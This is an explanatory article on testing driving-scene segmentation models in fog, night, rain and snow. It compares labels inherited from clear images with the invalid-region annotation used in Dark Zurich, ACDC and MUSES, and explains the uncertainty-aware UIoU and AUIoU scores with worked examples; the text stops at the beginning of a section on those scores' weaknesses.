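# Invalid-region annotation versus inherited labels in bad-weather tests of driving-scene segmentation

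## Semantic segmentation and the two ways of testing it in bad weather

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a model assigns one class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. The resulting map does not separate individuals, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder appear as one patch of "person". Object detection, by contrast, draws a box around each car or pedestrian. In *MUSES*, a paper on a driving dataset of that name, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) describe segmentation maps as an essential input to the software that plans and controls an automated car's movements.

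Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images a car's camera records, and researchers test segmentation models under these conditions in two ways. Some photograph streets in real bad weather and ask annotators to mark the parts they cannot recognize. Others take clear photographs that already have labels, add bad weather with software and keep the original labels. When weather hides what a pixel shows, the two methods can differ on the correct answer for that pixel, so their scores can mean different things.

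### Cityscapes and its classes

Both practices build on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove a car with a stereo camera through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, in spring, summer and fall. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images finely, spending more than an hour and a half on each, and another 20,000 coarsely. The fine set has 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 1,525 test images, whose labels are private. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists the conditions as daytime with "good/medium" weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions needed specialized techniques and datasets.

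The annotators used 30 classes, 19 of which count toward the score. Eight of the 19 cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train), and eleven cover their surroundings (sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light). Some of the other classes, such as caravan and tunnel, are too rare to score. The rest belong to a group called void, whose pixels are all excluded from scoring.

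Void covers both objects without a class of their own, such as trash bins and animals, and parts of the image that the annotator could not make out. Cordts and colleagues told annotators to choose void wherever the content was unclear, and their definition of one void class, "static", includes areas that are hard to identify because of occlusion or distance. A small figure at the end of a Cityscapes street should therefore be labeled "person" only if someone could recognize it as one in the clear photograph. When two annotators independently labeled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96 percent of the pixels, and on 98 percent of those that neither had labeled void.

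### Intersection over union

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it compares the pixels that truly belong to the class with the pixels that the model assigned to it:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels in the class that the model assigned to it. FP (false positives) is the number the model wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number in the class that the model missed. The official rules on Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* page specify that these counts cover the whole test set, not each image separately.

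Suppose a test set contains 100 "person" pixels. A model marks 90 pixels as "person" and is right about 80 of them. Then TP is 80, FP is 10 and FN is 20, so the IoU is 80/110, or about 0.73. The model found 80 percent of the person pixels, but the IoU is lower because it also counts the 10 false positives. A mistake usually lowers the IoU of two classes, since a person pixel that the model calls "road" is a false negative for "person" and a false positive for "road". Predictions on pixels whose true label is void don't affect the IoU.

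The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of the IoU over all 19 classes, so "person" counts as much as "road" even though roads fill far more of the picture. Cordts and colleagues illustrated why this matters with a predictor that doesn't use the image and assigns each pixel position the class that occurs there most often in the training set. It reaches 80.0 percent IoU on roads, because the road is nearly always at the bottom of the picture, but zero on people, and its mIoU is 10.1 percent.

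Ordinary mIoU does not correct for the size of objects within a class. A pedestrian close to the camera covers many times more pixels than one far away, and so has many times more influence on the "person" score. This matters in fog, which hides distant objects first. Cordts and colleagues offer a second metric that gives more weight to the pixels of small instances.

Segmentation models also produce a confidence score for each pixel. The network computes one number per class, and a final step called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the pixel's softmax confidence. With 19 classes, it lies between 1/19 (about 0.05) and 1.

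### What a robustness test is meant to show

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. For example, a model trained on clear daytime streets may later be used in a car that drives in bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, list fog, rain, snow, nighttime and glare as examples of such shifts, and treat robustness to them as a condition of safe use in driving. A robustness test measures how much of its performance a model keeps under the shift.

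In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) define robustness by how a model trained on clean data performs when validated on corrupted data. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, ask users of their benchmark not to train on any of its 15 test degradations, and supply four others for use during development. They do so because networks trained on one kind of distortion often do poorly on others, and no training set can cover every condition on the road. Testing a model on the same corruptions it was trained on would therefore not show how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

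Such a test gives a model's score under bad conditions, usually reported next to its score under good ones. Michaelis and colleagues report both scores and their ratio. A model may score higher than other models in snow merely because it scores higher everywhere, and the ratio helps show whether it is actually robust to snow.

All of this assumes that someone knows the correct label for every scored pixel of the bad-weather image. Labeling a clear-weather image mostly takes patience, but in dense fog it may be impossible to determine the correct labels from the photograph.

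### A pedestrian far down a foggy street

In a real photograph of a foggy street, the spot where a distant pedestrian stands may be an even gray. An annotator cannot tell that anyone is there, so any class she assigned would be a guess. In *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019) call such a region invalid, meaning that even a human cannot determine its class from the image, and call the rest of the image valid. Their annotators record the invalid regions in a separate map, and their metric accepts "invalid" as a correct answer there.

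The annotator may then get help, for example from a reference image of the same place in clear daytime conditions. It can reveal the building behind the fog, or the edge of the sidewalk. It helps less with a pedestrian, who was probably not there when the reference image was taken. Any regions that remain unclear after the annotator has used all the aids stay unlabeled and are left out of the scoring.

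The synthetic test starts with a clear-weather photograph from Cityscapes. A pedestrian at the far end of the street is small but recognizable, and an annotator outlines her and labels her "person". A program then adds fog by blending each pixel toward the fog's color, more strongly for more distant objects, which leaves the far end of the street almost entirely gray. The program changes only the image, so her outline stays in the label file. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) describes its foggy images as ones that "automatically inherit" the annotations of the clear originals. The scoring therefore counts "road" or "building" at the pedestrian's pixels as an error and "person" as correct, regardless of whether an observer could see her in the fog.

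If the hidden pedestrian in the earlier example covers 20 pixels and the model misses her entirely, the inherited label raises the false negatives from 20 to 40 and lowers the IoU for "person" to 80/130, or about 0.62. With those pixels left unlabeled, the same model output would still have an IoU of 0.73. The difference for "person" alone changes the mIoU over 19 classes by about 0.6 percentage points.

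Bad weather is hard to photograph on demand and slow to label, which led Sakaridis and colleagues to simulate fog. Software can produce any amount of fog at a chosen density, and it yields pairs of images that differ only in the weather, so the clear and foggy scores refer to the same streets. The reason for marking invalid regions is safety. Sakaridis and colleagues argue in the nighttime paper that if a vision system can mark its own prediction as invalid, the driving software has a chance to avoid the consequences of a missed pedestrian. A benchmark should then reward a model for being confident or unsure in the same places as a human. The same three researchers wrote the paper on simulated fog and the paper on invalid regions, so the two practices hardly belong to rival schools.

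Added weather does not always hide objects. Michaelis and colleagues open with pictures in which a detector fails after software has added snow, although the objects are "still clearly visible to a human eye". Inherited labels cause no problem in such pictures. They differ from invalid-region annotation only where the degradation is strong enough, or the object far enough away, that a person can't see it either.

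### What is in the scene and what the image supports

The pedestrian's label can mean that a person stood at that spot when the camera took the picture, or that an observer who has only the picture can tell that a person is there. A label that is correct in the first sense is scene-true, and one that is correct in the second is image-supported.

In a clear photograph, scene-true and image-supported labels nearly always coincide, so clear-weather benchmarks don't need to distinguish them. Cityscapes annotators had only the photograph and its neighboring video frames to work from, and their instructions were to choose void when in doubt, so anything they labeled as a person was visible as a person. Fog removes information from the image without changing the street. The label "person" therefore stays scene-true however dense the fog is, but it is no longer image-supported once the fog is dense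 enough.

| The pedestrian in | Label at her pixels | Scene-true? | Image-supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a clear Cityscapes image | person | yes | yes |
| the same image with light synthetic fog | person (inherited) | yes | yes |
| the same image with dense synthetic fog | person (inherited) | yes | no |
| a real photograph in dense fog, if an aid reveals her | person, with a mark for "invalid" | yes | no, and the mark records this |
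| a real photograph in dense fog, if no aid reveals her | none | – | – |

The third and fourth rows carry the same class label, but the real photograph also has a record that the class did not come from the image. Sakaridis and colleagues store the class and this record in separate maps. The semantic map H holds the classes that the annotator could establish with the help of the reference image, and the binary invalid mask J is 1 where the image alone was not enough and 0 elsewhere. Inherited labels correspond to H without J.

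Neither property is quite absolute. Scene-true labels follow conventions. Under Cityscapes' labeling policy, for example, sky visible between a tree's leaves is labeled as tree, and anything visible through a car window is labeled as car. Image support depends on the observer, who in these datasets is a human annotator. A network could in principle detect contrast too faint for the annotator to see.

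### The main datasets

Three datasets of real photographs have invalid regions or an equivalent mark, and two synthetic ones have inherited labels.

- Dark Zurich contains images from drives through Zurich by day, at twilight and at night, of which only night images have annotations: 151 in the first version, and 201 in the extension that *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) describes.
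- ACDC, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) introduced in *ACDC*, contains 4,006 real images in nearly equal shares of fog, night, rain and snow, each with an invalid mask.
- MUSES contains 2,500 real images, 2,000 of them in adverse conditions, together with readings from a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which the annotators could also consult.
- Cityscapes-C, which Michaelis and colleagues first made for object detection, applies 15 common corruptions (standard software degradations such as noise, blur and snow) at five severities to the 500 Cityscapes validation images.
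- Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to 20,550 Cityscapes images, 550 of which inherit the fine hand-drawn labels.

All five use the same 19 classes for segmentation, so researchers can train a model once on clear Cityscapes images and score it on any of them.

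## How annotators mark regions whose class cannot be determined

Annotators labeled each image in Dark Zurich, ACDC and MUSES in two steps. They judged it first on its own, then with a reference image and, in ACDC and MUSES, further aids. The first step establishes what a person can recognize in the image. In the second, they assigned a class to as many of the remaining pixels as possible, so that a benchmark can score them too. The datasets differ in what annotators recorded at the first step, so "invalid" doesn't mean quite the same thing in all of them.

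### Dark Zurich: the mask comes first

To obtain reference images, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same routes through Zurich several times in one day, starting in daylight and ending at night. They set one route aside for testing. They took an image from that route's night drive every 50 meters or 20 seconds, whichever came first, and paired each one with a daytime image of the same place.

The annotator first sees only the night image. She marks a region as valid if she can "unquestionably assign" it to one of the 19 classes or can tell that it belongs to none of them. All other regions form the invalid mask J, which she does not revise later.

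The annotator then labels the classes using the daytime image. Suppose the upper part of the night image is black, and she could not tell whether it showed sky or an unlit building. If the daytime image shows a building there, she labels the region "building" in the semantic map H, but it stays marked as invalid in J. In scoring, either "building" or "invalid" counts as correct for these pixels.

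The car was never in exactly the same position on both drives, so an outline copied from the daytime image would be slightly off in the night image. The annotator therefore draws invalid regions conservatively and may leave an unlabeled strip along their edges. She also leaves unlabeled anything she cannot identify even with the daytime image.

The 151 test images contain about 313 million pixels, of which 272.2 million have a class. Of the pixels with a class, 56.7 million, or about 21 percent, are invalid. The roughly 13 percent of all pixels without a class don't count in the scoring. They include the strips along the edges, objects outside the 19 classes, and regions that nobody could identify.

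The invalid share varies a lot even within one city. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* adds 50 validation images from another route and reports a total of 366.8 million labeled pixels, 90.2 million of them invalid. Subtracting the test images leaves 94.6 million labeled pixels on the new route, 35 percent of them (33.5 million) invalid.

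### ACDC: a draft and its completion

In stage 1, ACDC's annotators drafted class labels from the adverse image alone and left blank whatever they could not make out. In stage 2, they completed and corrected the draft using the reference image and the video the adverse image came from. The invalid mask comes from comparing the draft with the final labels. A labeled pixel is invalid if its label changed between the two stages.

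Annotation took 3.3 hours per image on average. Stage 2 had a limit of 20 minutes, not counting quality control, and annotators had instructions to label road users first, along with distant or unclear objects that the weather had affected most. Some blank regions in ACDC may therefore be ones that the annotator could identify but had no time to label, such as a patch of grass hidden by fog but recognizable from the reference image.

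Of the 8.3 billion pixels in the 4,006 adverse images, 84.9 percent are labeled and valid, 7.5 percent are labeled and invalid, and 7.5 percent have no label. About 15 percent of the pixels therefore lacked a reliable label after stage 1, and with the aids, annotators could label half of them. For most of the 19 classes, more than 5 percent of the labeled pixels are invalid.

ACDC's current version also has panoptic labels, which give each pixel a class and separate individual cars and people. It includes labels for 1,503 of the clear-weather reference images, for a total of 5,509 annotated images. The pixel shares above refer only to the adverse images.

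### Doubt and error in the two masks

J marks the places where the annotator was unsure in Dark Zurich, and the places where her first label was missing or wrong in ACDC. These are usually the same places, but a region that she labeled confidently but wrongly is marked only in ACDC.

Suppose snow covers a curb and the annotator confidently labels the edge of the road as sidewalk, but the reference image then shows that it is road. Under ACDC's rule, the pixels become invalid because their label changed, so a model that labels them invalid is correct. Under Dark Zurich's rule, the annotator has already marked the region as valid. She can still enter the correct class in H, but J does not change, so a model that labels the pixels invalid is wrong.

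| With the image alone, the annotator | With the aids, she | Dark Zurich | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| names the right class | confirms it | valid | valid |
| confidently names a wrong class | corrects it | valid | invalid |
| cannot name a class | finds one | invalid | invalid |
| cannot name a class | still cannot | unlabeled, not scored | unlabeled, not scored |

Each rule has merit. ACDC's mask covers regions where the image misleads a careful person as well as regions where it leaves her in doubt, and a misleading image is arguably no better a basis for a confident answer than an unclear one. But annotators may also change a label to correct a slip, such as a carelessly drawn outline, in a region that anyone could recognize. The mask includes these regions too, as if the image had caused the mistake. ACDC's pixel counts combine corrected labels with newly added ones, so we can't tell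 from them how much of the 7.5 percent comes from mistakes.

The difference in rules also affects comparisons between the datasets. Invalid pixels make up about 8 percent of the labeled pixels in ACDC and 21 percent in Dark Zurich's test set. Most of this gap probably arises because all of Dark Zurich's annotated images show night, while only a quarter of ACDC's do, but the different rules may also contribute.

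### MUSES: separate marks for class and instance

Brödermann and colleagues extended ACDC's procedure to individual objects. An annotator may be certain that a dark mass at the roadside consists of parked cars (the class) but unable to see where one car (the instance) ends and the next begins.

If the annotator cannot tell a region's class, she labels it "unknown class". If she recognizes it as something outside the 19 classes, such as a wheelchair, she labels it "other class". If it belongs to a class of countable objects, such as cars or people, she also assigns it to a particular object, or to "unknown instance" if she cannot tell which. Classes such as road and sky have no instances, so she labels only the class.

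She goes through these decisions twice. At stage 1 she has only the camera image. At stage 2 she also has a sequence from the same place in clear daytime weather, the neighboring frames of the video, enhanced versions of the image, and data from two other sensors. The lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and the event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel. Comparing the two sets of labels gives each pixel one of three difficulty levels:

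- Not difficult: the annotator gave the same class and, where there is one, the same instance at both stages.
- Difficult instance: the class stayed the same, but the instance changed or is still unknown.
- Difficult class: the class changed or is still unknown.

A "difficult class" pixel is most like an invalid pixel in ACDC, and it too can result from a confident mistake. However, the "difficult class" level also includes pixels that still have no class after stage 2, which are not counted in ACDC's 7.5 percent of invalid pixels. Brödermann and colleagues put the share of "difficult class" pixels at 24.5 percent in their main text and 23.5 percent in their appendix. Excluding unlabeled pixels lowers the share to about 10 percent, much closer to ACDC's figure.

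The share depends strongly on the conditions, at 10 percent by day and 44 percent at night, and 19 percent in snow and 41 percent in fog. It also depends on the class. Among labeled pixels, 3.4 percent of those showing road or cars have a difficult class, meaning that the annotator could not correctly classify them from the camera image alone, compared with 16.6 percent for people, 21.6 percent for bicycles and 37.2 percent for terrain.

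Using the extra aids took a lot of time. Brödermann and colleagues report 11,827 hours of annotation, an average of 4.6 hours per image, divided equally between the stages. The easiest scenes took 3 hours and the hardest 8 hours 40 minutes. For scenes of medium difficulty, which made up more than half, drawing the labels took 1 hour 45 minutes at stage 1 and 1 hour 15 minutes at stage 2. After each stage, a second annotator spent an hour or more looking for mistakes in these scenes.

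Stage 2 produced about one and a half times as many labeled objects as stage 1 and 10.3 percent more labeled pixels. After stage 2, 78.5 percent of all pixels had a class.

| | Dark Zurich (test set) | ACDC | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated images | 151, all at night | 4,006, all adverse | 2,500, of which 2,000 adverse |
| Aids at the second step | daytime image | clear-weather image, video | clear-weather sequence, video frames, enhanced images, lidar, event camera |
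| Source of the mask | annotator's own judgement of what is clear | labels that changed | labels that changed or stayed unknown |
| Pixels with a class at the end | 87% | 92% | 78.5% |
| Invalid or difficult pixels among them | 21% | 8% | about 10% |
| Time per image | – | 3.3 hours | 4.6 hours |

Labels based on indirect evidence could be wrong more often than labels read directly off the image. Brödermann and colleagues tested their usefulness by training one model on the stage 1 labels and another on the final labels. On ACDC's test images, the model trained on the final labels reached an mIoU of 72.0 percent, compared with 70.0 for the other. On Cityscapes, which has no bad weather, they scored almost the same (73.1 and 73.3). The gain was larger on MUSES itself, from 73.8 to 77.1, but that test favors the model trained on the final labels because it uses the same kind of labels. The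 ACDC result is better evidence because ACDC's labels come from separate annotation work. It suggests that the added labels are mostly right, though it gives no error rate.

### Pixels that lack a class for other reasons

An invalid region is easy to confuse with several other things that a benchmark may exclude or treat specially.

Cityscapes' void group combines unrecognizable regions with recognizable objects that have no class of their own. The two-step protocols separate them. A trash bin under a streetlight is valid in Dark Zurich, because the annotator can see that it belongs to none of the 19 classes. It is left out of the scoring only because it has no class in H. In MUSES it would be "other class" and not difficult. A building hidden by darkness is invalid in Dark Zurich, but it counts in the scoring if it is visible in the reference image, whereas Cityscapes would leave it out.

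The same distinction applies to unknown objects, which are absent from a model's training data, such as a sofa lying on the highway. A good system should flag the sofa as unfamiliar, but the image may show it perfectly clearly, and the gap is in the model's training. A pedestrian hidden by fog belongs to a class that every model here was trained on, but the image lacks the information needed to identify it. A test of invalid regions therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles unfamiliar objects.

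WildDash, an earlier benchmark of difficult driving scenes, has what its makers call negative test cases, which Sakaridis and colleagues describe as entire images that a model should treat as invalid. Sakaridis and colleagues took from WildDash the principle that both "invalid" and the true class can be correct answers for the same pixel. They applied it to regions because a night photograph usually contains a well-lit road next to a pitch-black park, and a judgement about the whole image cannot express this difference. A model could then answer "invalid" on the well-lit road too, so they had to add a penalty for doing so.

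### Night images labeled without such a protocol

When Sakaridis and colleagues published Dark Zurich in 2019, they knew of only one other dataset with fine and reliable labels for night driving, WildDash, which had 13 night images. BDD100K, a large general driving dataset, had 345 night images with dense labels. They inspected these and found severe labeling errors in about 70 percent, especially in the dark regions they would have marked as invalid. A common error was labeling sky as building.

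Such errors can distort a robustness test if models make them too. Segmentation models trained on daytime images have trouble with a black sky. One model in the Dark Zurich experiments reached an IoU of only 0.4 percent for sky, even though it had been adapted to night. If a model and the annotator both label the dark sky as a building, the benchmark counts the model's answer as correct, and a better model that recognizes the sky would lose points.

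The 70 percent figure is best taken as a rough estimate, because it comes from the researchers' own inspection, made while they were presenting a competing dataset. It also doesn't show which part of their protocol prevents this kind of error, since the annotator's freedom to declare a region invalid, the daytime image and the extra checking could each do so. Still, labeling sky as building looks more like a guess about something the annotator could not see than like a carelessly drawn outline.

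### How firm the line is

A mask based on what an annotator can recognize may vary from one annotator to another. Sakaridis and colleagues had different annotators label 20 of the Dark Zurich images a second time. The two sets of labels matched in class for 93.5 percent of the labeled pixels and in validity for 95 percent. The class agreement is somewhat lower than the 96 percent that Cordts and colleagues found for clear Cityscapes images, but it is good for night photographs.

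The 95 percent agreement on the masks is high partly because most pixels are plainly valid. Two people who each marked 21 percent of the pixels as invalid at random would agree on about 67 percent of all pixels. If the 20 images have the same invalid share as the whole test set, and both annotators marked equally large areas, the 5 percent disagreement means that each annotator considered valid about one in eight of the pixels the other marked invalid. The sample is small and covers only night images, and the MUSES paper reports no comparable figure.

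The line can also shift with how the annotator views the image. She can make out less of a dark photograph on a dim screen in a bright room than on a good monitor. In the MUSES protocol, the aids at stage 2 include enhanced versions of the image. If brightening a dark corner reveals a bicycle, the information was already in the camera image, but the annotator could not see it at stage 1. She changes her label, and the pixels are marked "difficult class". A segmentation network works directly with the pixel values and may have no trouble with them. For such pixels, the mask shows what a person could not see on an ordinary display, rather than what was missing from the image.

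Time also affects how much of an image gets labeled, since an annotator who can study a faint shape for ten minutes may recognize it instead of leaving it blank. ACDC's annotators had 20 minutes for all of stage 2, whereas MUSES' annotators took between 45 minutes and nearly two hours to draw the labels at that stage. ACDC still has a larger share of labeled pixels, but the images and sensors also differ, so readers can't tell from the two shares which protocol was more thorough.

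Moving objects are a more serious problem, since a reference image taken at another time rarely shows them. In Dark Zurich, the daytime image is the only aid. If darkness completely hides a pedestrian, the annotator may leave the area unlabeled, in which case a model is not penalized for missing the pedestrian. Or she may see a sidewalk there in the daytime image and label the area "sidewalk". That label is wrong, but nothing in the night image could reveal the error. The check with two annotators would not catch it either, since both would rely on the same daytime image.

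Video helps, because a pedestrian who is invisible in one frame may pass under a lamp a second later. Lidar helps more directly, because it measures the scene at almost the same moment and needs no daylight. But fog weakens lidar as well. Brödermann and colleagues found that 22.3 percent of the labeled objects in their foggy images had returned no laser pulses, and 43.4 percent fewer than ten. These figures cover only the objects that annotators managed to label. Objects that neither the camera nor the lidar picked up may be missing from the labels. The foggy images have on average 2.1 labeled objects each, compared with 9.6 in clear weather. Brödermann and colleagues say this is because individual objects are harder to identify in fog and because heavy fog occurs mostly in the countryside, where there is less traffic.

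The protocols thus extend scoring to regions that Cityscapes would have ignored, but the worst regions remain unlabeled and are left out of the score. Such omissions can change the score considerably, as an experiment with MUSES indicates. Brödermann and colleagues scored the same model on the same images against both the stage 1 labels and the final ones, using panoptic quality, which measures how well a model finds and outlines each object or region. The score was 58.0 percent on the stage 1 labels and 46.9 percent on the final labels. At night it fell from 51.7 to 39.4 percent. If annotators had stopped after stage 1, the model would have looked 11 points better overall. The 21.5 percent of pixels that still have no class after stage 2 include everything that the annotators could not identify with any of their aids, and a model would probably do worse there than on the pixels that stage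 2 added.

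## How uncertainty-aware scores are computed and what they reward

Uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) gives a model credit on invalid pixels for predicting either the right class or "invalid", whereas ordinary IoU gives credit only for the right class. Sakaridis and colleagues introduced UIoU with Dark Zurich, and computing it requires both the semantic map H and the invalid mask J. ACDC and MUSES each have their own extension of the metric.

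### The confidence threshold

Segmentation models normally assign each pixel one of the 19 classes and cannot label it "invalid". Adding a twentieth class could require new training images with marked invalid regions. Sakaridis and colleagues avoid this by using the softmax confidence that most models already produce. They replace the predicted class with "invalid" wherever the confidence is below a threshold θ.

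If a model labels a pixel "road" with a confidence of 0.55, the pixel keeps that label at a threshold of θ = 0.5 but becomes "invalid" at θ = 0.6. At θ = 1/19, the lowest possible confidence, every pixel keeps its class. As θ rises, the model abstains on more of the image, and a good model should abstain on the invalid regions first.

The threshold is a convenience, not a necessary part of the metric. UIoU works just as well for a model that outputs "invalid" directly.

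### Five sets of pixels

To compute UIoU for one class, the benchmark sorts pixels into five sets:

- True positives (TP) belong to the class, and the model assigned them to it.
- False positives (FP) belong to another class, but the model assigned them to this one.
- False negatives (FN) belong to the class, but the model assigned them to another one.
- True invalids (TI) belong to the class, the model abstained, and the annotator marked them as invalid.
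- False invalids (FI) belong to the class and the model abstained, but the annotator marked them as valid.

The score is then

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

and the mean UIoU is its average over the 19 classes. If the model never abstains, TI and FI are zero and UIoU equals IoU.

The invalid mask affects the score only where the model abstains. If the model predicts a class on an invalid pixel, it gets the same credit or penalty as on a valid one. Pixels without a class in H don't count toward the score, so abstaining on them doesn't raise it.

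TP, FN, TI and FI add up to the number of pixels in the class at any threshold, so the denominator is the size of the class plus the false positives.

### A worked example

Suppose a class has 100 pixels, 70 of them valid and 30 invalid. A model labels 63 of the valid pixels and 9 of the invalid ones correctly, and it has no false positives. Its IoU is 72/100, or 0.72. On the valid pixels alone it would be 63/70, or 0.90. The table shows how the score changes if the model abstains on some of the pixels.

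| The model abstains on | TP | TI | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0.72 |
| exactly the 30 invalid pixels | 63 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 20 invalid and 10 valid pixels | 59 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 0.79 |
| everything | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, before abstaining, the model had correctly labeled 5 of the 20 invalid pixels and 8 of the 10 valid pixels. By abstaining, it gains credit for the other 15 invalid pixels and loses credit for the 8 valid pixels it had gotten right, so its score rises by 7 points.

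Within this class, abstaining on an invalid pixel raises the score if the model's label was wrong and makes no difference if it was right. Abstaining on a valid pixel lowers the class's score if the label was right, and never raises it. A model that abstains everywhere gets a score equal to the share of the class's pixels that are invalid, here 0.30.

### When abstaining raises the score

Sakaridis and colleagues prove that UIoU for a class exceeds IoU if every invalid pixel has lower confidence than every valid one and the model makes at least one mistake involving the class on an invalid pixel. The result holds at a confidence threshold that separates the invalid pixels from the valid ones.

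In the proof, the model at such a threshold abstains on all the invalid pixels and none of the valid ones, so there are no false invalids. Invalid pixels of the class being scored that the model had labeled correctly move from TP to TI, which leaves the score unchanged. Those it had labeled wrongly move from FN to TI, which raises the numerator. Invalid pixels of other classes that it had wrongly assigned to this class are no longer false positives, which lowers the denominator. The second assumption ensures that at least one of these improvements occurs.

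The theorem's guarantee holds only if a model separates the two groups perfectly, which real models are unlikely to do. The score can still rise without perfect separation, as in the third row of the table. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this on Dark Zurich with RefineNet, a network trained on clear Cityscapes images, and with DMAda and GCMA, two versions of it adapted to night. For each model, the highest mean UIoU at any threshold was about 3 points above the mean IoU. The three models ranked in the same order at every threshold, with GCMA first.

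The ranking of models can also change with the confidence threshold. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* adds a fourth model, MGCDA, and reports gains of 2 to 3 points. MGCDA scores slightly higher than GCMA at low thresholds, but GCMA is clearly ahead at high ones. The paper attributes this to MGCDA's relatively low confidence on valid regions, which makes it abstain on too many of them as the threshold rises. Ordinary IoU would not have revealed this difference, because the two models have nearly the same mIoU (42.5 and 42.0 percent).

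Finding the best threshold for a test set requires scoring the model against the test labels. A car would have to use a threshold chosen beforehand, so the highest UIoU overstates the score to expect in driving.

### AUIoU and the ACDC baselines

ACDC uses the average UIoU (AUIoU), which removes the need to choose a single confidence threshold. Each submission contains a class for every pixel and a separate confidence map with values between 0 and 1. The benchmark computes the mean UIoU at many thresholds across that range and averages the results. The confidence map can come from any method, including softmax or a second network.

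In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested three networks, each with three confidence maps. The first map was constant at 1, so the model never abstained and AUIoU equaled IoU. The second was the softmax confidence. The third, oracle confidence, was copied from the true invalid mask, with 0 at invalid pixels and 1 at valid ones. The labels were the same for all three maps, so any difference between a network's scores is due to the confidence map. All values are percentages.

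| Network | Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | constant | 63.6 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| | softmax | 60.6 | 51.4 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| | oracle | 67.9 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepLabv2 | constant | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| | softmax | 51.9 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| | oracle | 56.7 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
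| DeepLabv3+ | constant | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| | softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| | oracle | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

The scores for the four conditions come from separate models, each trained and tested on one condition, while the "all" column comes from models trained on all four together, so the "all" score is not an average of the others. The networks are old, so the table is more useful for showing how the metric behaves than for showing what segmentation models can do.

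Oracle confidence, which assumes perfect knowledge of the invalid mask, adds 8 to 9 points at night, a little over 4 in fog, and about 1.5 in rain and snow.

Using softmax confidence instead of constant confidence usually lowers AUIoU. For DeepLabv3+ on all conditions, it falls from 70.0 to 67.8 percent. Softmax confidence gives a lower score in 13 of the table's 15 comparisons and an equal score in one. The exception is DeepLabv2 at night, where it raises the score by half a point. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is not a good proxy for confidence.

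Training a model to recognize invalid regions did not help either. The model was a network by Bevandić and colleagues with a second output for detecting outliers, which was trained on ACDC's invalid masks. The learned confidence gave an AUIoU of 52.0 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for constant confidence.

The oracle gains are probably larger than any model could achieve, because ACDC's invalid mask also covers annotation mistakes that were later corrected. Oracle confidence is zero at those pixels too, but a model cannot tell from the image where an annotator made a mistake.

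### Why the oracle score is not accuracy on valid pixels

With constant confidence, RefineNet scores 14.2 points lower at night than in rain. With oracle confidence, the gap shrinks to 6.8 points. The oracle score counts all invalid pixels as correct instead of leaving them out. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that about half of the original gap came from regions nobody could recognize, or that RefineNet is only 6.8 points worse at night on the visible parts of the images.

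In the worked example, the score on valid pixels was 0.90, but the UIoU with perfect abstention was 0.93 because the 30 invalid pixels raised both the numerator and the denominator. If the class had 30 valid and 70 invalid pixels and the model still labeled 90 percent of the valid ones correctly, its UIoU would rise to 0.97 because there would be more pixels on which to abstain, even though the model would be no better at recognizing anything.

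This raises the night score more than the rain score if night images have more invalid pixels. Suppose a single class had RefineNet's two oracle scores, 61.1 at night and 67.9 in rain, with no false positives. Suppose also that 15 percent of its pixels were invalid at night and 3 percent in rain. Its scores on valid pixels alone would then be about 54 and 67, a gap of 13 points. These shares are invented, but they show that the gap on valid pixels could be nearly as large as the original one. To measure it, a benchmark would have to compute IoU on valid pixels separately.

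The hidden pedestrian in the earlier example shows the same effect. The IoU for "person" was 0.62 when the model missed her and 0.73 when her 20 pixels were left unlabeled. If the annotator used video to label her and also marked her pixels as invalid, a model that abstained on them would have a UIoU of 100/130, or 0.77, which is higher than the score with her pixels left unlabeled.

### Two weaknesses that follow from the definitions

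The formulas imply two weaknesses. One is that a wrong label affects the scores of two classes, while a false invalid affects only one. Sakaridis and colleagues write that abstaining on a valid pixel incurs the same penalty as an incorrect label, but this is true only of the score for the pixel's true class.

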